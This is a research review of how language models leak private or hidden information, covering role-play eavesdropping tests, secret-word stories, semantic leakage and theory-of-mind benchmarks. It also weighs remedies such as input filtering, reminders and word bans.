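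| Model | Foreign speech | Speech out of earshot | Passed on permitted speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 94% |
| Average of the 11 smaller models | 82 | 87 | 88% |

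Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. They almost always repeated what their characters were free to repeat, so their low leakage wasn't just a result of saying little. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked foreign speech at 26 points, and at 36 points with an explicit mark on the remark saying that the character hadn't understood it. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high cut the 26 points to 3.

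Zhang had switched off the open-weight models' reasoning, but this doesn't seem to explain why they leaked foreign speech. With reasoning on, the average leak of foreign speech in seven of them hardly changed. Qwen3.8-27B's leak of speech out of earshot fell from 73 to 18 points, while GLM-4.7-Flash's leak of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89.

Size doesn't explain the difference either. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in one about ten times larger. The smallest may have leaked less only because it was worse at reading the foreign sentence, but the larger one hadn't learned to avoid using the content.

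### From 0 to 62 with a new layout

A model that passes this test in one format can fail it in another. Gemma-4-31B leaked speech from out of earshot at 51 points in Zhang's first set of scenes and hardly at all in the second. The two sets differed in the system prompt, character description, layout of the scene record and wording of the question, so Zhang replaced these features of the second set with those of the first, one at a time.

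Changing only the layout raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on 96 new scenes. The layout mattered much less for Qwen3.8-27B, but a different character description raised its net use from 9 to 68. Changing only the question raised Falcon-H1-34B from 31 to 100. Swapping all four features raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at 1 or below.

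In every version, the record listed the character as unable to hear. When asked directly about hearing, Gemma-4-31B answered correctly in at least 87 percent of the first set of scenes and in all of the new ones. If it used that answer whenever it spoke, a new layout should have made little difference.

### Keeping the remark out of the input

In the most reliable remedy that Zhang tried, software edits the scene before the model sees it, replacing each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe. If Alex secretly puts the glove in the church, for example, the model reads only that Alex appears to put something away. Across the 11 open-weight models, this lowered average net use from 61 points to zero.

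Zero leaks is unsurprising, since a model can't repeat a remark it never received. It is more useful to know that the method didn't stop characters from passing on information they were allowed to have. Deleting hidden events altogether also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the parts they could have noticed in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent when the software supplied those parts.

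Models did worse when they had to filter the information themselves. In one version, they first rewrote the scene from the character's point of view and often cut too much. Qwen3.8-27B replaced a Japanese remark with a note that Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese. Its use of foreign-language remarks that the character could understand fell from 86 percent to zero.

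The gentler instruction, to list what the character could perceive before answering, cut net use by about 65 percent on average and barely affected permitted speech. How well it worked depended on the list. Gemma-4-31B and three other models kept the hidden object or place out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing, while GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech. Adding a rule alone, that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, lowered net use by about 20 points and permitted use by 9.

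Filtering the input requires a correct record of who has access to what, which a game designer can write down because they decide it. The airline's chatbot has no record of what each customer has read, and it needs the fare rules to answer the question, so those can't be filtered out. Filtering also can't remove facts that a model learned in training, such as those in Han and colleagues' test.

Zhang suspects that the models continue the scene as a novelist would, knowing everything in it. When they wrote the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character, the leak was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for speech out of earshot, only 6 points less than in role-play. An earlier study, *Is this the real life?* (2024), pointed out that much research on simulated conversation has one all-knowing model write every part, which never happens in real conversation.

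### Which story had the violin?

Models can leak a secret into a story even when the task doesn't call for it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026), the researchers gave seven models a secret word such as "violin", "patience" or "copper", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. None of the stories contained the word, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose word was "violin", described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant, its wood still carrying a warm amber glow".

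To measure subtler traces, Holtzman and West showed two stories that a model had written with different secret words to another copy of that model, and asked it which one had the secret "violin". A reader that could see no difference would be right 50 percent of the time. In a harder test, the copy saw one story and had up to 20 guesses to name the secret word.

| Writer | Right story, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story, writer told to actively hide it | Word named outright, writer told not to reveal it |
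|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

The instruction not to reveal the word helped four of the five models compared. When the prompt said only "Your word is" followed by the word, readers picked the right story 97 to 100 percent of the time for those four. Adding the instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by 57 for GPT-5.4. For Opus, readers were right 78 percent of the time with or without the instruction. People told to conceal a hidden shape mentioned it more often than people who weren't, but these models didn't show that pattern. However, a model may take "Your word is" as a request to write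 about the word, which would make the instruction look more effective than it was.

### Room to choose

Short jokes didn't reveal the secret, and readers scored between 46 and 55 percent on them. Opus told the same joke about not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so that joke couldn't reveal which of the 11 was the secret.

Greater length can bring the leak back, but length alone isn't enough. Jokes with a setup of several paragraphs leaked about as much as stories for Sonnet (72 percent) and DeepSeek (70 percent). Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long, but only Llama's leaked clearly, apparently through its choice of topic. When its secret word was "violin", it wrote about live music. A story leaves the setting, characters and plot open, and the secret can influence any of those choices.

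Holtzman and West also report that the leak grows with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leak, while readers scored 84 percent on stories by the 70-billion-parameter model. In the Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59 percent at 4 billion parameters to 83 or 84 percent at 12 and 27 billion. If each model read its own stories here, as in the main test, a small model's low score might only reflect poor reading. Stronger readers do find more. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for DeepSeek itself. Having one strong reader judge the stories from models of every size would show whether the smaller models actually leak less.

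The secret's influence can also move to another word. Holtzman and West told models with the secret "violin" to focus on "copper" and to mention neither. For Llama, the score for the real secret fell from 79 percent to 51, about chance, while the score for the decoy was 71. DeepSeek and Opus showed a partial shift and Sonnet almost none. In 75 attempts to name a word outright, readers found the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both in one story. With so few successes, chance alone would lead readers to find both words in only one or two stories, so finding none is weak evidence for Holtzman and West's interpretation that a story reflects one word or the other.

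### Writing away from the secret

In a stricter version, Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid any theme, image or wording that someone could associate with the secret. Readers then picked the correct story much less often than chance for every model except DeepSeek. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate and drives at over 90. A reader asked which of two stories had the secret "patience" would naturally pick the other one.

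A score far below 50 percent is still evidence that the secret affected the text. GPT-5.4's readers were right only 9 percent of the time, so someone who always took the opposite of their answer would be right 91 percent of the time. Sonnet's stories show how this can happen. Under the strict order, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse". Anyone who saw the whole batch could work out in which story Sonnet was avoiding something. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with numbers. Models avoid a number when told to protect it, so a reader who has studied the model can learn something from its absence.

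The strict instruction still worked for most purposes. Someone who comes across the story of the furious man has no reason to think of patience, and readers named the secret outright in 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45 under the milder instruction.

It is less clear whether telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, as it sometimes does in people. Psychologists call this the white bear effect, after an experiment in which people had to try not to think of a white bear. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports that the effect occurs in language models and grows stronger when longer or more meaningful text follows the instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) reports a milder effect. When told not to mention a concept, Llama 3.1 8B left out the word, but its text was still slightly closer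 in meaning to the concept than when the prompt never mentioned it (d = 0.23). The model's hidden states also contained clear traces of the concept, though these were generally weaker than when the prompt asked for it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in other models. They represented a word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, but more strongly than when nobody had mentioned it. Most of this evidence suggests that telling a model to avoid a word weakens the word's influence without removing it.

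### Do all seven models leak?

Holtzman and West state that all seven models leak, counting scores below 50 percent as reversed leaks. This claim is hard to accept for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under the ordinary instruction.

Their significance tests treat the 420 answers for each model as independent, but the answers seem to come from only 15 stories, one per word, since 15 stories make 105 pairs and each pair gives four questions (two words, in two orders). If the stories contained no trace of their secret words and a reader ranked all 15 by how well they suited "violin", the violin story would land at a random place in the ranking. Averaged over 15 words, the score would typically miss 50 percent by about 8 points by chance. Scores near 79 percent are far outside that range, but GPT-5.4's 42 and Gemini's 45 are within it.

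GPT-5.4 also scored below 50 percent with two other sets of words (41 and 33 percent), so its stories may carry a weak reversed signal. Holtzman and West write that other models can't read this signal, if there is one. Opus picked the right GPT-5.4 story 43 percent of the time and DeepSeek 50 percent. The evidence for Gemini is even weaker, since its reader was right 48 percent of the time when it had to tell a story with a secret from one without.

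The strict order gives better evidence that the secret can affect these two models' writing, because scores of 9 and 21 percent are too low to be luck. But a story that points away from the secret helps only a reader who knows the writer was told to hide something. A story about a furious man could come from a model that let its secret word, "anger", slip out or from one avoiding its secret word, "patience", and a reader who doesn't know about the order can't tell which.

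Even a reader with that knowledge may not use it. Holtzman and West told readers that the writer had deliberately avoided its word and that they should look for conspicuous absences. The score rose above chance only for Grok (70 percent) and Opus (60 percent). GPT-5.4 rose from 9 to 43 percent, so it was no longer consistently wrong but still scored below chance. Reversing every answer it gave without the advice would have worked much better, but only someone who had already scored such tests would know to do that.

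The results therefore support the narrower claim that, when told only not to reveal the secret, five of the seven models left traces of it that a reader could use. The evidence is weaker for Grok than for the other four.

### Leaks with no secret to keep

Models' output also shows traces of words in the prompt that nobody has asked them to hide. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this semantic leakage. Given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

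To measure the effect, the researchers ran each of 109 prompts with and without the irrelevant word and checked which output was closer to that word in meaning. Without leakage, the output from the prompt containing the word would be closer half the time. Across the 13 models tested, it was closer 67 to 78 percent of the time on one automatic measure, and human raters who didn't know the purpose of the study also found the effect. It also appeared in longer texts, such as GPT-4o's story about a child called Coral, who lives by the sea, collects shells and meets friendly crabs. A human author might make the same choices for Coral, so not every case is a mistake, but few people would assume that someone who loves koalas eats eucalyptus.

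A model told that a man likes yellow may be taking this too seriously as a clue about him, perhaps by picturing someone who would enjoy a yellow bus. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts that state one person's preference and then turn to another person, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. In a related test, the models had to give the likely gender of someone who had walked past a place or thing that people associate with women, such as a cosmetics store. They answered "female" 35 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when the person was walking down a street.

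So a word can shape a model's text just by appearing in the input, no matter whom it concerns. In some of their prompts, Holtzman and West gave models a word without calling it secret, and the word's effect on the text is a case of semantic leakage. For most of the models, telling them to keep the word secret reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

### Nobody asked the writers about their readers

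In the role-play study, the character speaking lacks the information, and so does the companion who asks what was said. A character who leaks the remark tells it to the companion as news. If anything, the model correctly behaves as though the companion needs to be told.

The stories do have a reader who isn't supposed to find out the word, but Holtzman and West never asked the writers how that reader would interpret the text. As with the revealing hints in the Chameleon, Sonnet may have underestimated what its reader could work out, or the word may have influenced its choice of scene without it considering a reader.

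The curse of knowledge probably doesn't explain the leak, because it should make a writer too cautious, and these writers stayed well away from their secrets only under the strict order. In semantic leakage, a model can also produce the same kind of trace when it has no secret to keep from anyone. The leak alone is therefore not evidence that the model has a false belief about a listener.

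## Why models make these errors and what reduces them

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed what Eve knew, it began with the four keywords, so it was wrong about what a listener knew. But a violin can appear in a model's story without the model making any assumption about the reader. These errors probably have different causes, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

Researchers have offered four explanations. A model may work out what the listener knows and then fail to use that knowledge. It may write as though readers can see everything above the current line, because readers of its training text usually could. Telling a model to avoid a word may give that word more influence. Or the model may have too little evidence about the listener to judge what they know.

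### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In one story, a sealed can of crisps has gone mouldy, and Mary takes it off a supermarket shelf and heads for the till. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories like this, with three questions about each. Does Mary know about the mould? Will she pay or report it? Given that she paid, was that reasonable? The right answers are that she doesn't know, will pay, and acted reasonably. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

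| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |

All six models almost always recognised that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting what she would do. Scores far below 50 percent in the last column mean that the models usually gave the answer that would suit someone who knew about it. The question in that column can be read another way, since buying mouldy food isn't a good idea whatever the buyer knows, but the question about what Mary will do is not ambiguous in this way.

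Gu and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but struggle to apply it. Another possibility is that a model may work out what Mary knows only when a question brings it up. To test whether a reminder helps, the researchers put the model's own answer about Mary's knowledge into the prompt before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent for predictions and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent for judgments. Since the model could use the conclusion when it was in the prompt, its original errors may have come from never drawing that conclusion.

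GPT-4o is a better example of unused knowledge. With the reminder, its accuracy rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent on predictions but only from 15.3 to 42.2 percent on judgments, even though the prompt now included the model's own statement that the person didn't know.

A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had much less effect than the reminder. It changed the three tested models' predictions by between −2 and +6 percentage points.

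### Good estimates and poor moves

Sobotka and colleagues looked for knowledge that the models had but didn't use. In one of their games, a model and an opponent each choose between two options, and a table in the prompt gives the payoff for each combination. The opponent has a fixed tendency to favour one option, and the model can infer this tendency from past rounds. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the tendency from the model's hidden states. They then calculated which move would give the highest payoff if the probe's estimate were right.

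That move would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34 percent of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Moves based on the probe's estimate would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap.

The probe, rather than the model, may be estimating the opponent's tendency. A formula trained directly on the list of past moves did nearly as well, so the hidden states might contain little more than a record of those moves. However, the models also underused the estimates they gave in words, since when asked, they could state a tendency that justified a better move than the one they made.

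Other results suggest that the problem isn't specific to beliefs about other players. The models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". Putting the probe's estimate in the prompt changed their moves considerably but didn't reliably earn them more. The problem also seems smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between estimates and moves mostly disappeared with two options but returned with three.

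Knowing how an opponent tends to play is also different from knowing what a listener knows. The researchers also studied the game Chameleon, but they calculated the 95 percent figure only for the games with payoff tables. Their results show that models can fail to act on good information about another player, but not that this failure is why their hints in Chameleon give the secret away.

### Better judges than speakers

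A model that knows what a listener needs but doesn't use that knowledge when writing might still notice the problem in a finished message. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, had up to 14 models both produce and judge language on the same test items. In one task, the model completes a German sentence with one of two words, such as "the" or "a", only one of which fits the story. As a judge, it decides whether a completed sentence is appropriate.

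Guessing scores 50 percent in both roles, so this comparison is fair. Several open models were much better judges than speakers, with a gap of 56 percentage points for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time as speakers but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges.

The other two tasks compare speaking and judging less evenly. In one, a question contains a false assumption, and a good reply corrects it. Mistral-7B corrected it about 2 percent of the time as a speaker and was right a little over 30 percent of the time as a judge. But the judge chose among three labels, so guessing would be right about as often. In the third task, the judge decides whether a conclusion is true or false, while the speaker has to come up with a colour that completes it, so guessing alone would make a model look better at judging than at speaking.

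Models also weren't reliably better at responding to the items they had judged correctly. GPT-4o was an exception on one set of questions with false assumptions, where it replied well to 97 percent of the items it had judged correctly and 3 percent of the others.

The study is indirect evidence about the curse of knowledge, because only its false-assumption task involves a listener who knows less than the model. But it is relevant to one obvious remedy, having a model reread its draft as the listener would. Rereading may help a model that judges better than it writes, but there is little reason to expect it to help GPT-5.

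### Text written for a reader who has the whole page

In nearly all the documents a language model is trained on, the reader can see whatever came earlier. Someone who reads "as stated above" in an article, for example, can look further up the page. A model trained to continue such documents could plausibly learn to treat its whole input as something the reader has seen. This would explain why the airline chatbot referred the customer to fare rules that only the chatbot could see.

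Stories could encourage a related habit, because a narrator tells readers things that the characters don't know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes the idea that models fail questions about characters because they reason from this "omniscient perspective". Xiao Zhang suspected that the models that leaked overheard remarks in role-play did so for the same reason.

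The nearest thing to a formal argument comes from Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*. They write M for what a speaker means, U for the words and C for the context, and split the uncertainty about meaning into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U, C) + I(M; C|U)

H(M|U) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who has only the words is about the meaning. H(M|U, C) is the uncertainty that remains when they also have the context, and I(M; C|U) is the amount that the context removes. A workmate standing next to the slabs understands a builder's shout of "Slab!", but a stranger who reads the word on paper can't tell whether it is a request or a warning.

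The split leads to a limit on how often anyone can recover the meaning from the words alone. If p is the chance of success and there are K possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(K − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. If there are 17 possible meanings and the words leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which one is intended, a system that has only the words can be right at most about 72 percent of the time, however much text it was trained on.

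So text leaves out much of the situation that made it understandable, including who could see what. But the theorem is about a listener recovering a meaning, while the curse of knowledge is about a speaker choosing a message. The theorem also assumes that speaker and listener share a context, which they don't in the airline example. And the context, C, includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot receives.

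The training-text explanation is therefore plausible but has little direct evidence. Researchers could test it by training two small models on the same conversations, adding notes to one set about what each participant can see, and comparing how often the models refer to private information. Later training can probably override any habit that ordinary text creates. GPT-6 Sol presumably learned from plenty of novels, yet it hardly ever leaked hidden remarks in role-play.

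### Telling a model what not to say

An instruction not to mention a word has to identify the word, and everything in the prompt can affect what the model writes. Rana (2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, using 2,500 prompts that have a natural one-word answer. A typical prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids the word "Paris".

Write P₀ for the probability that the model gives the forbidden word when nobody has forbidden it. Across 40,000 answers, the chance of breaking the ban roughly followed

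P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀))

This gives 5 percent for a word the model would never have chosen and 45 percent for one it would always have chosen. A ban fails most often on the obvious answer, just as the obvious hint is the hardest to avoid in the Chameleon.

Rana compared each banned word's probability with and without the ban to find out whether the ban itself caused the failures. The ban had made the word more likely in 27 percent of failures and in 13 percent of successes. In another 40 percent of failures, it had made the word less likely, but not by enough. Most failures therefore seem to happen because the ban suppresses the word too weakly, not because it makes the word more likely.

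Averages across all the prompts show the same pattern. For words with P₀ of at least 0.8, Rana's figures imply that the ban lowered the probability by about 56 percentage points. For words with P₀ below 0.2, they imply almost no change, because small reductions in most prompts offset large increases in a few. So a ban is useful for words the model was already likely to use, but may be pointless or occasionally harmful for other words.

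Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, doesn't explain why some instructions to avoid a word fail and others work. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a banned concept slightly less attention overall than a requested one, although some parts of the model gave it more.

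The best-known evidence that banning a word can make a language model more likely to use it is weaker than it looks. Mann and colleagues compared the probability of a banned word soon after the ban with its probability after a long passage of other text. But a word that has just appeared tends to be more likely even if nobody banned it. Separating the two effects requires a prompt that mentions the word without banning it. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions. Another, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no increase in the banned word's probability.

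Models mostly obey bans on words in the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word for others to guess but may not use a list of related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave two models 194 cards from the Italian edition. Gemma-3-4B's descriptions obeyed the rules 34.0 percent of the time when it wasn't shown the list, and 91.2 percent of the time when it was. If naming a word usually made a model say it, showing the list should have lowered that rate.

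Leaving the banned word out of the instruction may not help. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, a ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" moved the text towards white bears about as much as a ban on the name did, though both shifts were small. Rana suggests banning "any cities" instead of "Paris", but hasn't tested it.

This explanation also covers only part of the problem. Words can shape a text even when no instruction forbids them, and nobody had told the airline's chatbot to avoid class C. In most of the models Holtzman and West compared, an instruction not to reveal the secret word made the stories less revealing.

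### Evidence that learning takes away

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023) disputes psychologists' common explanation that the curse comes from relying too much on what one knows. In four experiments, participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. When they had to answer each question before estimating, studying made their estimates less accurate overall and worse at separating easy questions from hard ones.

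Before studying, people can use their own difficulty to judge what others know. If someone struggles to name the capital of Burkina Faso, other people probably do too. After studying, every answer comes easily, so ease no longer indicates what a novice would know. The study's participants relied less on their own experience as they studied, but when the experimenters reduced that reliance further, their estimates of what others knew didn't get more accurate. The study concludes that people who have learned the answers lack good cues about what others know.

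Lowering w in the weighted average gives more weight to the uninformed view. This helps only if the speaker still has a reasonable idea of what that view is.

The explanation also seems to apply to facts that a model learned in training. A model that can answer almost every exam question can't use its own failures to tell which questions students find hard. This fits the findings that weaker models often made better simulated students and that models rated exam questions as easier than they were.

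It carries over less well to private information in a prompt. GPT-5 could tell from the story that Mary didn't know about the mould, and most models in the role-play study could say that a character hadn't heard a remark, so they had the cue they needed. A developer can also recover the uninformed view by running the model again without the private text.

### Filtering the story or adding a reminder

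Several remedies try to make a model answer from the listener's position. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a two-step method called SimToM. The model first lists the events a character knows about and then answers the question from that list. The paper reports a substantial improvement over existing methods, with no extra training.

The method depends on the list being accurate. In the version of its prompt that *PICTURE* (2026) reproduces, a character knows about everything they do and everything that happens in the room while they are there, but nothing that happens there after they leave. These rules suit stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is out. They don't account for an owner who hears about the move by phone, or a person in the room who doesn't understand the language being spoken.

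A wrong list can make the errors worse. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found that step-by-step reasoning can amplify an error when a model starts from the wrong perspective. Filters can also remove too much, as some did in the role-play study.

*PICTURE* instead reveals characters' lack of knowledge rather than hiding it, according to its subtitle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement with the reminder about Mary suggests why this might work. The story still included the mould, but the prompt also stated that Mary didn't know about it. In Guo and colleagues' study, a similar sentence about the director also worked well, but a question about visibility did not.

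A reminder suits the airline better than a filter, because the chatbot needs its fare rules. But the private text stays in the input and can still affect the wording. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* describes a compromise in which the model gets notes on what a character could observe, followed by the full story, and is told to use only the notes. The model can still read the full story, so this depends on it obeying the instruction.

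Methods that act on the output instead can guarantee that particular words don't appear. Candussio and colleagues blocked the forbidden Taboo words as Gemma-3-4B wrote, and its compliance rose to between 96 and 99 percent, from 91.2 percent when it was instructed to avoid them. They counted a description as guessable if the start of the target word was among a model's ten most likely guesses. With Gemma-3-4B as the guesser, 17.0 percent of descriptions were guessable under one form of blocking and 11.3 percent under the instruction. They suspect that the instruction makes the model too cautious. The difference is only about 11 cards, so it is uncertain how much that caution reduces guessability.

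They also tried changing the model's hidden states, which had made some Chameleon hints vaguer. The resulting descriptions were guessed correctly more often, 21.1 percent of the time, but only 55.7 percent of them followed the rules. Many were probably easier to guess because they used the forbidden words.

### Finding out about a particular listener

If the speaker lacks evidence about a listener, the simplest remedy is to ask. Instructing Qwen3.5-27B to ask more wasn't enough, and the model needed further training to learn when to ask. Such training may partly undo the effects of preference training. Letting the listener ask questions may also help, though there is little evidence for this. But questions take time, and a speaker with a secret can't ask an eavesdropper what they have worked out.

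A speaker can also learn from what a listener does. In *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024) built Codenames players that start with several possible models of their teammate, as White and colleagues' clue-giver does. The models differ in which words they treat as related and in how much they read into a clue. The simplest guesser picks the words closest to the clue, while a more sophisticated one also considers why the clue-giver didn't choose another clue.

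After each action a by the teammate, the player updates the probability of each model m:

P(m|a) ∝ P(a|m) · P(m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models of a teammate are equally likely at first. Given the clue "wave", one model gives a 60 percent chance that the teammate picks "ocean", and the other gives 20 percent. If the teammate picks "ocean", the first model's probability rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75 percent.

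The clue-giver then chooses the clue with the highest expected score, averaged over the models. A card from its own team counts as +1, a neutral card as 0 and an opponent's card as −1. The assassin subtracts as many points as the team has cards.

Bills and colleagues report that these players do better when they are uncertain about a teammate's word associations. The method should reduce inference errors because it corrects the speaker's prediction of how the listener will interpret a message. But its models of the teammate are older word-number programs, and a person may not resemble any of them. The researchers add random noise so that a surprising guess never rules a model out completely, which keeps the player learning but doesn't supply a better model. The method also needs several rounds with the same partner, and the airline's customer may ask only one question.

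Speakers and listeners can also learn from being told when they were wrong. *Taking Perspective in Communication* (Damen, 2020) tested increasingly explicit ways of drawing people's attention to another person's point of view. Instructions did little for speakers describing shapes or readers judging sarcasm, but Damen reports that feedback on people's estimates improved their perspective-taking in the last study.

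But feedback doesn't always help people. It didn't reduce bias among the Chicago students who guessed about company earnings, possibly because a correction about one company reveals little about the next, while a reader who keeps misjudging how sarcasm comes across can apply the same lesson each time. Models may not learn much from feedback either, since their clues in Dixit barely changed when they could remember earlier rounds.

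### When more reasoning helps

Reasoning gives a model a chance to consider what the listener knows, but the model may not use it that way. In one SimpleToM story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. When asked what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o reasoned that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It wrote out several steps without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

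Telling models to think step by step raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions in these stories from 49.5 to 62.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 77.2 percent. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy barely changed. For all three models, the reminder about what the person knew worked much better.

Models that reason by default also varied widely. o1-preview predicted behaviour correctly 84.1 percent of the time, but o1 scored 58.8 percent, or 60.2 percent with more reasoning effort. GPT-5 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered without reasoning. Today's best models may do better than these, but reasoning also had mixed effects on the newer models in the role-play study.

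Reasoning helps more reliably when the model has a definite rule to check. In the game Taboo, reasoning raised the share of GPT-OSS-20B's descriptions that obeyed the rules from 72.2 to 97.4 percent. But it didn't consistently make the described words easier to guess, since that depends on the listener as well as the list of forbidden words.
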